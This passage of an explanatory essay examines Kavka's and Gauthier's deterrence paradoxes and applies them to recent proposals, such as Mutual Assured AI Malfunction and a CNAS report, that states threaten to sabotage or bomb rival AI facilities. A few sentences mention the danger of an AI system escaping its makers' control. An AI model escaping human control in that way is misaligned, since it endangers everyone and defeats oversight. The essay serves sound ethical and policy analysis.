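# Threats against AI facilities and the wrongful-intention paradox of deterrence

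## What is threatened: cities in nuclear deterrence, AI facilities in recent proposals

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making them expect a bad result from it. In the best-known example, the United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the Cold War ready to destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons in reply to an attack, each hoping this would prevent one. Many people who accepted the policy also thought it would be monstrous to carry out the threat. The reply would come too late to prevent the attack, and it would kill millions of people who had no part in ordering it. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that such cases set ordinary moral principles against each other, since it can seem right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. The philosopher David Gauthier found a related puzzle about rationality.

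Since 2025 some writers on strategy have proposed a different threat, that if a state races to build superintelligence (roughly, an AI system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field), its rivals will disable the project by covert interference or, as a last resort, by bombing. Disabling such a project could arguably be right if the project endangered everyone. If it would be right to carry out the threat, it is unclear whether making it is still paradoxical.

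Kavka's paradox arises because making the threat looks good while carrying it out looks terrible. With threats against AI facilities, carrying out the threat may look good too, which suggests that the paradox doesn't apply. Whether that is correct depends a great deal on exactly what one state threatens to do to another and when it would do it.

### Threats, intentions and bluffs

A shopkeeper can deter thieves by prosecuting everyone she catches or by keeping the expensive bottles in a locked cabinet. Prosecution is deterrence by punishment, because she threatens a harm that follows the theft and does not stop it. The cabinet is deterrence by denial, because it leads thieves to expect to fail.

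A little notation helps here. Suppose a would-be thief values success at *B*, puts the chance of success at *s*, must pay a cost *c* for trying, and expects with probability *p* to suffer a harm *H* afterwards. The attempt is then worth

*sB* − *c* − *pH*

to him, and a deterrent works if it brings this sum below what he would get by staying at home. Punishment works through *pH*. Denial works mainly through *s*.

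The distinction matters morally because it affects whether the threatener still has reason to carry out the threat once deterrence has failed. If the shopkeeper had no cabinet, she might hire a guard to stop thieves at the door. When a thief ignores the guard and grabs a bottle, the guard still has a good reason to do as he threatened, because doing so saves the bottle. If the thief has already drunk it, prosecuting him can't save it, so the shopkeeper needs another reason to prosecute, perhaps that the thief deserves it or that it will deter the next thief.

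Threats usually involve a conditional intention, which is an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. Someone who intends to take the bus if it rains has this intention even on dry days. A householder can intend to claim on her insurance if her house burns down while hoping that it never does. In deterrence, the threatener forms the intention in order to prevent the condition from arising. A government intends to retaliate if attacked so that nobody will attack.

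Someone can also make a threat without intending to carry it out. A father might tell the children fighting in the back seat that he will turn the car round when he has no intention of doing so. The expectation that he will do it deters the children, and a good bluff produces the same expectation as a sincere threat. In principle, a government might therefore keep its nuclear deterrent and avoid the terrible intention by bluffing. This would still be deceit, but deceit is a much lesser wrong than planning mass killing. The difficulty is mostly practical, because a nuclear threat depends on thousands of people who train to carry out an order, and a rival's intelligence services watch them for signs of hesitation. Even if a president privately resolved never to give the order, the missile crews would still intend to obey it. What follows therefore deals mainly with threats that the threatener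 intends to carry out.

### The nuclear case

Mutual Assured Destruction is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. It depends on weapons that would survive a first strike, above all those on submarines. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for much of the 1960s, roughly defined the destruction required as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American officials have also said that their plans did not target population as such, but this makes little difference to people who live beside a military or industrial target. Either way, the arrangement puts each side's population at risk to guarantee its own government's conduct, and the threat would lose much of its force if the people could move out of reach.

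Retaliation, the carrying out of a threatened harm after the forbidden act, is hard to defend because it comes only after the threat has failed to deter. If one state threatens another and is attacked anyway, it must then decide whether to fire at the attacker's cities. A strike on missiles that the attacker has not yet launched could still protect people, which would make it a late and partial form of denial, but firing on cities protects nobody at home. A shopkeeper who punishes a thief can still claim to be deterring the next one, but that justification is worth little after a nuclear attack, when there may be no next occasion.

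### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a condition modeled on and named after nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Sabotage here means any deliberate disabling of an AI project, from covert interference to bombing.

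*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version of their summary for an online forum, describes two dangers that the arrangement is meant to prevent. A state in a hurry might lose control of its AI, which "jeopardizes the security of all states". Or the state might build and control a highly capable system, in which case it becomes "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". Either outcome endangers rivals, so they have reason to stop the project before they know which will happen.

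The danger of losing control of AI supports sabotage better than the danger of dominance does. Loss of control would endanger the racing state's own citizens along with everyone else, so a saboteur could claim, with some plausibility, to be acting for their sake too. Dominance would endanger only people in other states, so a state that sabotages a rival to prevent it is protecting itself. It may also be protecting its own chance of dominating, which is a much less attractive reason.

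Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible forms of interference in an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage, by which a state learns what its rivals are building.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades a project without announcing itself as an attack.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in plain view.
4. Physical attack on data centres, the large buildings full of computers in which developers train and run AI systems.
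5. Wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect that rivals would probably not need the fourth step. Espionage by itself disables nothing, but it gives a state the knowledge on which the later steps depend. The second, third and fourth steps are all denial, because they lower the rival's chance of success, *s* in the notation above. A state that carries them out after its warning has failed still stops the project, which was the purpose of the warning. This is very different from nuclear retaliation. The fifth step, harm to something unconnected with AI, is punishment of the old kind, because it makes pursuing an AI project worse for the rival without stopping it.

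The three men also advise states to build large data centres far from cities. The advice has a Cold War precedent in McNamara's 1962 proposal that both sides in a nuclear war should spare each other's cities and fire on military forces, although the doctrine of assured destruction soon overshadowed that idea. Nuclear deterrence depended on the threat to people within range, but moving data centres away from cities would not weaken the AI deterrent. A threat to disable a data centre is just as effective when nobody lives near it, and a state is presumably readier to believe the threat if carrying it out would not involve a massacre.

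So far the proposal looks like a reply to Kavka, but its wording leaves unclear whether states are to carry out sabotage or only threaten it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define their regime as one in which a bid for dominance meets "preventive sabotage", which taken literally is an act against a danger that has not yet arrived. In the forum text, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while in another version of that sentence they "may threaten to sabotage" such projects "for deterrence". These are different policies. A state following the first simply sabotages its rivals' projects, while a state following the second hopes never to act, and sabotage is a sign that something has gone wrong. Someone could approve of either policy and reject the other. This report's question, whether the rightness of an act carries over to the threat of it, arises only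 for the second.

It is also unclear how far the three are recommending anything. They say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads them as forecasting that great powers will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing. He breaks the forecast into claims that can be tested separately, which is the right way to assess whether the regime would work. Because forecasting an attack is not the same as threatening one, the moral question begins when a government adopts the forecast as policy, announces a red line (the point at which it will carry out the threat) and prepares to act on it.

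Deterrence by denial can also work without sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at the research organisation RAND, also fear that the first state to build a very capable AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they also draw on the Cold War. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and build up the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A rival who expects its new weapons to achieve little has less reason to use them, and nobody has to attack a data centre. If a strategy like this were enough, it would be hard to defend the threat of sabotage as necessary. But it is aimed at the use of powerful AI in conflict, and it offers much less against the other danger, a system that escapes its makers' control.

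### From proposal to policy debate

Think tanks that advise the American government have also discussed stopping a rival's AI project by force. A December 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), placed a "nuclear deterrent-like policy of military preemption" at one end of the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. It placed a government crash programme to build AGI at the other end. The commentary itself urged humility, on the ground that nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

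Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program, discusses the matter at length in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August. He treats bombing Chinese data centers as a last resort, but the headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents it as a recommendation. The article also has him suggesting that AGI is inevitable. Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge, and instead reasons from a hypothetical world in which it is imminent or already exists. His nine recommendations include that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it could intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies.

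The body of the report does discuss force, in an order much like the escalation ladder of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. According to TechRadar, Stokes writes of sabotaging the leading state's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and judges that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are the "final option", which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* also reports him saying that conventional munitions could destroy a data centre, and that Washington should begin to assess what intelligence it would need to justify the more aggressive measures. He does not claim that the United States has a justification for striking.

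Stokes's scheme differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in two ways that matter for the moral argument. First, it is one-sided. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a condition that binds every state, so that an American bid for dominance would also invite sabotage, while Stokes asks what the United States should do about China. TechRadar's writer asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Second, Stokes is mostly planning for an act rather than a threat. A government that privately rehearses an intervention has not threatened anyone, though the rehearsal may have much the same effect as a threat if the rival hears of it.

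He also weakens the case for force by arguing that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might prove unworkable. If he is right, a state that bombs a data centre to prevent its rival's dominance may be acting against a threat that would never have materialised. He also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case it is hard to see where a red line could be drawn.

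The Chinese reaction was quick and hostile. In September Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". This seems wrong as a description of Stokes's report, which discusses how to disable a facility, whereas terrorists ordinarily aim to frighten a population. But the charge covers the talk as well as the bombing, so on this view a threat against a data centre is already an offence. The newspaper also stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons, and questions where the category of targets would end once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". This worry has some basis. The Intercept (2026) reported that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf this March, in retaliation for a war that was not about AI development.

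The editorial writers saw the report as more than a planning exercise. They pointed to the centre's close ties with the US government and warned that its extreme ideas could become policy. One newspaper's editorial is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond. But deterrence depends on what the other side expects, and these readers expected aggression. They showed no sign of seeing a rule that would also protect China.

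*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha whose headline calls the American proposal utterly reckless, objects that a technology which does not yet exist has become a reason for attacking China's civilian infrastructure. A defender of sabotage can answer that it may be too late to act once the technology exists. But the objection does point to a real weakness in the comparison with the nuclear case. Nuclear retaliation comes too late to protect anyone, whereas a strike on a data centre would have to come before anybody could be sure that the project would succeed or what its owners would do with it.

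## Kavka's paradoxes: when it seems right to intend a wrong act

Most people would say that a man who plans a murder has done something wrong, even if he never gets the chance to commit it. The same reasoning seems to condemn a government that plans to destroy a rival's cities if the rival attacks, knowing this would be wrong, no matter how well the plan keeps the peace. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that this reasoning fails in certain cases, and that a government could be right to form such a plan. This seemed to lead to two further conclusions that he found much harder to accept.

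### The Wrongful Intentions Principle

This reasoning rests on the thesis that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do, which Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He remarked that philosophers rarely argue for it, although writers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham seem to have accepted it. He gave three reasons why it looks so obvious. First, if the victim dies of a heart attack before a would-be murderer can strike, most people think the would-be murderer is as bad as one who succeeds. Second, if he changes his mind on the way, they think he has corrected a fault, which implies that he had one. Third, people often find it convenient to treat an intention as the beginning of the act, and the beginning of a wrong act is presumably wrong too.

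The heart attack and the change of mind mostly show what the man's character was like, either that he was wicked or that he became less so. Only the idea that an intention is part of the act bears directly on whether he did wrong in forming it. We usually don't need to separate the question of character from the question of wrongdoing, since people who form murderous intentions are generally wicked and generally do wrong in forming them. Kavka's argument depends on cases where the two questions have different answers.

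The principle seems to cover conditional intentions as well. Kavka imagines that he intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, and that the neighbour happens to say nothing. Kavka says he would then be as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had heard the insult and killed the man. This seems right, because the neighbour's silence is luck, much like the heart attack. So he extends the principle to say that if it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should those circumstances arise. By the extended principle, it is wrong for a government to intend to massacre civilians if attacked, even if nobody ever attacks it.

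### Special Deterrent Situations

Kavka's main example is a nation, N, that faces a nuclear-armed rival. N's leaders believe that only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack, or nuclear blackmail that would end in the rival's domination of the world. They are confident that a sincere threat will work, and they fear that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Kavka calls their position a Special Deterrent Situation. Someone is in such a situation if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

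1. He probably has to form a conditional intention to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do roughly as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence took place anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

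The fourth condition does the most to produce the paradox. N's leaders would have some reasons to retaliate, since retaliation would punish the people who ordered the attack and keep them from ruling the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, hold back the recovery of everyone else and perhaps spread enough fallout to end the human race. The reasons against retaliating win, and the leaders know beforehand that they would win. If retaliation were going to be right when the time came, the leaders would be intending something right, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle would give nobody grounds to object. (A defender of threats against AI projects would say that this is where the two cases differ.)

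The first condition excludes anyone who could get by with a bluff. Kavka thought bluffing would generally be promising, so there would be few actual Special Deterrent Situations. Bluffing is unpromising for a bad liar, for someone whose opponent is shrewd and knows him well, and for a group that must make decisions collectively. He noted that writers on strategy often claim that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate. If they are right, the nuclear balance may fit his definition. He thought the paradoxes would matter even if nobody were ever in such a situation, because people who accept the principle without exception would be relying on such situations never arising.

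Kavka later rewrote the third condition. Kavka, in *Some paradoxes of deterrence*, the revised text that opens his 1987 book on nuclear deterrence, requires that a rational utilitarian evaluation should substantially favour having the intention. (Utilitarians judge acts by how well or badly things go for everyone as a result.) He doesn't write out the calculation, but a simple version explains the change. Suppose that the chance of an attack is *q* without the intention and *r* with it, that the attack would do harm *A* and retaliation harm *R*, and that a defender who has the intention would carry it out. Then forming the intention reduces the expected harm if

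*r*(*A* + *R*) < *qA*.

If the attack and the retaliation would do equal harm, the intention has to cut the chance of an attack by more than half to reduce the expected harm. If it cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected harm falls from 0.1*A* to 0.02*A*. If it only cuts the chance to 6 per cent, the expected harm rises to 0.12*A*, so it would be better not to have the intention even though it makes an attack less likely. The comparison therefore has to include the probabilities as well as the sizes of the harms. The paradox arises because the intention can greatly reduce expected harm before an attack, but retaliating after one only adds *R*.

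### The assumption about catastrophes

To get from these four conditions to what someone ought to do, Kavka assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when the stakes are very high, as when a very large number of lives are at risk. He restricts this assumption in three ways. A great harm must be at stake, not merely a great benefit. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to act. And the act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

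The restrictions are meant to make the assumption hard to reject. Many people doubt that one may do a serious injustice to one person to benefit others, but fewer doubt it when the alternative is a catastrophe that would itself involve great injustice. Philosophers such as Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who treat some moral rules as nearly absolute, allow that a catastrophe might justify an exception. Kavka added the limit on risk for absolutists, who allow no exceptions. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to deliberately kill an innocent person can consistently accept that people may run a small risk of coming to do so.

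An absolutist can still refuse Kavka's offer to accommodate him by extending his prohibition from killing to intending to kill. Kavka saw this, and the 1987 text offers to accommodate "some" absolutists rather than "the Absolutists", as in the 1978 paper. But the absolutist then needs to explain why the intention is as strictly forbidden as the act, or he has only restated the principle that Kavka is questioning.

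### Right to intend, wrong to do

In a Special Deterrent Situation, it would be wrong to retaliate, by the fourth condition. But forming the intention to retaliate is probably necessary, and very likely sufficient, to prevent a terrible and unjust offence. The expected consequences heavily favour forming the intention, and because it will very likely work, there is only a small risk that the defender will ever retaliate. So, given the assumption about catastrophes, it is right to form the intention. This gives the first paradox, that it can be right to form the intention to do something wrong, even for someone who knows that doing it would be wrong.

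In his book Kavka presents the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true:

- It would be wrong to retaliate if the offence took place.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the offence.
- If it would be wrong to do something under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it should those conditions arise.

He observed that the American Catholic bishops, in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, appear to endorse all three. This may be because they had to find a consensus within their church, but anyone who wants a consistent view must reject at least one.

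Kavka traces the paradox to the "autonomous effects" of intentions, which occur whether or not anyone carries out the intention. A woman who intends to go on holiday in August may enjoy July more, even if she then breaks her leg and never goes. Such effects are usually trivial compared with those of the act, so it does no harm to judge an intention by the intended act. In deterrence, the effect that matters is the rival's restraint. The intention produces it, and if the rival is restrained, the intended act never takes place. People who apply the Wrongful Intentions Principle look only at the act, so they leave out the one consideration that could justify the intention.

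People also form deterrent intentions for unusual reasons. A man who intends to rob a bank generally wants to rob it, or at least wants the money. A government may want to have the intention to retaliate without wanting to act on it. It accepts some risk that it will retaliate, but, as Kavka says, we can't infer that it desires evil, either as an end or as a means.

The man with the rude neighbour does wrong even if he formed his intention in order to stop the insults, because killing someone is a wildly excessive way to prevent an insult. The philosopher James Sterba raised a better example, a gunman who sincerely intends to shoot you unless you hand over your money. He too hopes that he won't have to shoot, and his threat will probably work. Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing a serious injustice, and changes the story so that he is. In the new version, you stole the money from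 the gunman, who needs it at once for an operation to save his child's life and has no other way to get it back. It is then much less clear that he does wrong in forming the intention, though some people will still condemn him.

### The prison of virtue

If it is right to form the intention to retaliate, a good person in N's position should want to form it. Kavka argues that a person who is both good and rational cannot. She would know that there are conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, and being good, she would treat them as conclusive reasons for her. It would then be irrational for her to be disposed to retaliate anyway. She therefore cannot intend to retaliate, and she cannot form the intention because that would mean having it.

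She could promise herself that she will fire if attacked, but that may not be enough to make her intend it. If someone promises herself that she will jump off a bridge if it rains tomorrow, but sees that she has every reason not to jump, it's hard to believe that she intends to. Kavka allows that a few exceptional people might produce the disposition just by resolving to have it. He denies that it would be a rational intention, because a rational intention to do something has to come from the person's view of the reasons for doing it, and here the reasons all concern the benefits of having the intention.

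A vengeful person can intend to retaliate, and so do what the situation requires, because he wants to punish the attackers however much this harms other people. Kavka contrasts this with the Right-Good Principle, which holds that doing something is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Most people would accept this principle, with exceptions for a good person's mistakes or ignorance. In N's case, the good person is neither mistaken nor ignorant, and her goodness prevents her from forming the intention.

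It is odd to call an act right for someone who cannot perform it, and in his book Kavka added the words "if they could" to this paradox. The revised claim is more careful but still strange, because it would still be better, on the eve of a catastrophe, to have a vengeful leader than a good one.

### Corrupting oneself on purpose

A good leader who sees this might try to become worse. Strategists had already suggested that a defender whose threats nobody believes should hand control of the retaliation to people with a strong desire for revenge or to a machine that fires automatically. Kavka adds that the defender could instead rely on her own future self. She would have to start a process, such as re-education, that she expects to make her care more about retribution than about the lives of innocent people. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the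 hope of picking up the other students' habits.

If the stakes are high enough, the assumption about catastrophes implies that she ought to make the attempt. So a rational and morally good person may sometimes be right to corrupt herself deliberately. This conflicts with what Kavka calls the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately lose one's moral virtue. Many people regard this as more than one duty to weigh against others, because a person who gives up her virtue gives up what leads her to fulfil the others.

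An obvious objection is that a good person who tries to become wicked will probably fail, and would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that she can bluff while she tries to change, and that when the offence would be disastrous, even a small increase in the chance of deterring it is worth a great deal. He adds that some people already have the wrongful intention, and the same argument implies that it would sometimes be wrong for them to reform. This version seems more disturbing than the original because it requires nothing as bizarre as re-educating oneself. For example, a missile officer who began to have scruples would have a moral reason to suppress them.

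Nagel had written that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because someone who acts justifiably preserves her integrity. Kavka replies that people can lose their virtue not only by doing wrong but also by starting, for good reasons, a process that later makes them worse. Similarly, a man can be right to take a job that will ruin his health.

Kavka compares a person who refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, one who succeeds in corrupting herself, and one who sincerely tries and fails. We suspect the person who refuses of caring too much about his own purity, and we wonder whether the one who succeeds was ever very good. Kavka thinks we most admire the one who fails. This is probably true, although his failure leaves his country unprotected.

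### Condemning the intention

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle and concludes that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it requires an intention to kill innocent people. In the book, Kavka reconstructs an argument that Kenny thought decisive. If someone is certain that the condition for acting will never arise, he doesn't really intend anything. If he isn't certain, he might end up doing the wrong act, so it is wrong to form the intention. Kavka is willing to grant the point about certainty, but he objects that Kenny gives no reason, apart from the principle itself, why any uncertainty would make the intention wrong. If deterrence is likely enough to succeed, the remaining risk may be worth taking.

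A distinction that Kavka himself draws gives Kenny more support. A driver who speeds to the hospital with a sick passenger risks killing someone by accident, while a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks later killing someone deliberately. A government that intends to retaliate is in a worse position than the youth, because it has already decided what it will do if attacked. It seems evasive for the government to describe its own decision as a small risk, as though retaliation were something that might happen to it.

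Gerald Dworkin, another defender of the traditional view, explained what he thought was wrong with using civilians in this way. He imagined two devices, each able to deflect half of an enemy's incoming missiles. The first sends them to targets the defender chooses, and the defender chooses cities. The second can only return them to their launch sites, which might be near a city. Dworkin thought the defender could permissibly use the second device but not the first, even if the same number of civilians would die, because only a defender who chooses cities is using the danger to civilians as a means of preventing attack.

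Kavka accepts that the difference may reflect on the two defenders' values, but he denies that choosing cities makes the policy impermissible. He compares it to throwing a stick of dynamite out of a window to save oneself, even though it might injure passers-by. The comparison doesn't answer Dworkin, because throwing the dynamite would save the thrower just as well if the street were empty. He is not using the passers-by, whereas the threat to a city depends on there being people in it. Kavka would do better to rely on his claim that a small enough risk can be worth imposing even when it is a risk of using people as a means.

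A doctoral dissertation, *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), defends the principle in every situation, partly on the ground that abandoning it would mean looking for a corrupt leader, which no consequences could justify. Leaders who are willing to commit massacres are certainly dangerous, since they may act on that willingness in situations where it isn't useful. But this danger belongs in the calculation of expected harm. If it outweighs the benefits of deterrence, the case is not a Special Deterrent Situation. Counting the danger therefore makes such situations rarer, but it does not resolve the paradox about them.

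### Judging the intention and the act separately

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, accepts Kavka's conclusion that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He sees no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and he judges each on its merits. He rejects Gauthier's reply that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Lewis finds these cases sad because the right act might cause the wrong one.

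It is harder to judge the person who performs both. If nuclear deterrence were as the paradox describes, Lewis says, the crews in the missile fields and submarines would be great patriots who had done exactly what was needed to protect their country. They would also be "evil beyond imagining", because they would now be ready to massacre people purely for revenge. Lewis concludes that they would be a strange mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs a single verdict on them except a God who had to send them to heaven or hell.

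This works well for an observer but is less helpful to a leader deciding what to do, because nobody can plan to follow both of Lewis's judgments. A leader who plans to form the intention today and then do the right thing and hold fire if attacked does not intend to retaliate. At best she is planning a bluff. So the prison of virtue remains even if the two judgments no longer contradict each other.

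Kavka's later view is close to Lewis's. In the book he recommends limiting the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it doesn't cover deterrent intentions in Special Deterrent Situations. He concedes that there is something wrong with the intention, because it is an intention to act wrongly, and with the character of anyone who has it, but he denies that forming the intention must be wrong. This preserves most of what made the principle attractive, since the feelings that support it are mostly about wicked people.

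Martyna Pustoszkin, in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, has recently tried to keep all the claims that produce the paradox. She finds Lewis's solution convincing, but thinks we can avoid it by distinguishing an intention to deter from an intention to retaliate. On her view, the defender's real intention is to prevent an attack. She widens the principle so that every intention has the same moral status as what is intended. Since deterring an attack is good and retaliating is wrong, the intention to deter is good and the intention to retaliate is wrong. A defender might fulfil the good intention by bluffing, by preparing for anything and leaving the decision open, or by actually intending to retaliate. She concludes that a rational and moral leader can adopt a policy of deterrence.

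Kenny could agree that it is good to want to prevent a nuclear war. He condemns the means, and by Kavka's first condition the only means likely to work is a real intention to retaliate. Pustoszkin says that a leader who has this intention from the start is neither moral nor rational. So her view gives the same result as Kenny's where bluffing and indecision would both fail. If either would succeed, the case is not a Special Deterrent Situation.

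Pustoszkin notices a problem that is easy to miss when discussing a single defender. Leaders who have not decided whether to retaliate may still train their subordinates to intend to retaliate, because this makes the threat more credible. She thinks the leaders then do wrong by bringing about their subordinates' moral decline, even though they are right to try to protect the country.

### From wrongful intention to wrongful risk

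McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, considers the complaint about moral decline misdirected because it treats the people who run the policy as its victims, when the people to worry about are those who would die if it failed. McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence himself, but he rejects the usual argument against it, which he calls the Deontologist's Argument. (A deontologist holds that some acts are wrong in themselves, not just because of their results.) The argument is that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence requires a state to threaten, that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do, and that any credible policy of nuclear deterrence involves such an intention. He accepts that actual policies do involve it, but disputes the second premise, the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

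McMahan's first objection is a dilemma about whether the prohibition on the intention is absolute. If it isn't, defenders of deterrence can say that having the intention is a lesser evil, worth accepting for the sake of peace. Kenny rejected this reply, saying that it treats the willingness to commit a massacre as "a slight and almost metaphysical evil", but McMahan thinks it is a perfectly good reply if consequences are allowed to count. If the prohibition is absolute, he argues, successfully deterring an attack must be as wrong as actually using nuclear weapons, since nothing could excuse either. He finds this absurd, and he notes that even the bishops, who condemned the intention, did not call for immediate unilateral disarmament.

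The second half of the dilemma is doubtful. A school might absolutely forbid its teachers both to accept presents from pupils and to hit pupils, without supposing that the two are equally wrong. McMahan allows that one of two equally wrong acts may be worse, or more evil, than the other, but an absolutist can deny that a ban without exceptions shows how wrong the act is.

McMahan's examples are more persuasive. In one, two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia, face the same hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided, but they might well retaliate under the pressure of an attack. Their enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack them as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would certainly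 retaliate, while Incertia has a 10 per cent chance and would retaliate three times in ten. Sinceria then has a 1 per cent chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 3 per cent chance. The Deontologist's Argument condemns only Sinceria, which McMahan finds absurd.

In his other example, a head of state has sole control of her country's weapons and is certain that she would never fire them. She is bluffing, and she deceives her own officers, who sincerely intend to fire if she gives the order. The policy prevents a nuclear attack, and there is no chance that it will lead to one by her country. The argument still implies that the policy is wrong, because the officers conditionally intend to use nuclear weapons. McMahan thinks that she would instead have a duty to continue it. He rejects the reply that only the officers do wrong, because the citizens of a democracy could then likewise demand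 a nuclear deterrent and leave all the wrongdoing to their leaders.

McMahan concludes that deterrence is objectionable because it risks the use of the weapons. In place of the principle about intentions, he proposes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that risks wrongdoing in one's name. Any policy of nuclear deterrence that citizens of a democracy could support would carry such a risk, so there is a strong objection to supporting one. He doesn't claim that the objection is absolute, and it may give way if abandoning deterrence would have far worse consequences than keeping it.

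Kavka could accept nearly all of this, since he limited his assumption to acts that carry a small risk of inherent evil. A Special Deterrent Situation by definition involves a small risk and a very large benefit, so McMahan's objection would probably be outweighed there. The objection is much stronger against actual governments, whose leaders can only guess at the size of the risk.

### Whether nuclear deterrence is such a case

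Lewis thinks actual nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical, and that philosophers do harm by discussing it as if it were. The paradox requires the defender to know that retaliation would be useless, but after a large nuclear attack nobody could know this. The commander-in-chief would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some were, but not how much of the country survived or how many missiles the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy those missiles, or help stop the war, or achieve nothing while killing vast numbers of people. Lewis thinks it might well be right to launch one, as far as any choice could be right in such a position.

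If the people in charge of the weapons intend only a counterattack that would be right, they intend nothing wrong. If they intend a useless massacre, Lewis says, they were wrong to form that intention, because deterrence doesn't require it. An attack on the enemy's remaining weapons would do dreadful damage anyway, and the enemy cannot be sure that an angry government will stop there. Neither case satisfies all of Kavka's conditions. Lewis's point about ignorance explains why a government might be right to strike back at something. It does less to show that a government could be right to strike at cities, and in that case he relies on his belief that deterrence is easy.

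Kavka was less sure that deterrence is easy. He agreed that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would deter cautious governments, but he wanted a policy that would also work against a reckless leader, and that would never fail. He considered "Scrupulous Retaliation", in which a state intends to strike only military and economic targets far from population centres. This policy might deter less effectively, and if it made war more likely, it could put enemy civilians in greater danger. An enemy could also move its most valuable assets into cities, where a scrupulous government would not strike them.

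He also considered a policy of "No Intention", in which the leaders keep the weapons and the plans but don't decide whether to use them. Something like it may be possible in Britain, where, as Pustoszkin mentions, each new prime minister writes a letter with secret instructions on the use of a nuclear-armed submarine if an attack kills both the prime minister and the deputy. Officials destroy the letter unread at the end of the term, so a prime minister could order the crew to hold fire and no enemy would find out.

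Kavka doubted that a country would lose its intention to retaliate just because its leaders were undecided. Suppose that every member of a society secretly opposes retaliation but believes that everyone else supports it. Each of them intends to do nothing, but if an attack came, enough of them would probably do what they thought the others expected. He suggested that a group intends to do something if it has the means, has plans to use them and would be likely to carry out those plans. By this test, a country could intend to destroy its enemy's cities even if nobody in it did. Kavka concluded that we don't know whether his paradox applies to nuclear deterrence.

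## Gauthier's version: when it seems rational to intend an irrational act

The good leader in Kavka's argument cannot intend to retaliate because she cares about the people whom retaliation would kill. David Gauthier saw that a selfish leader, who has no such scruples, has much the same problem. Once an attack has come, she gains nothing by retaliating and may leave her own country worse off by provoking further strikes. A rival who understood this would have no reason to fear her threat.

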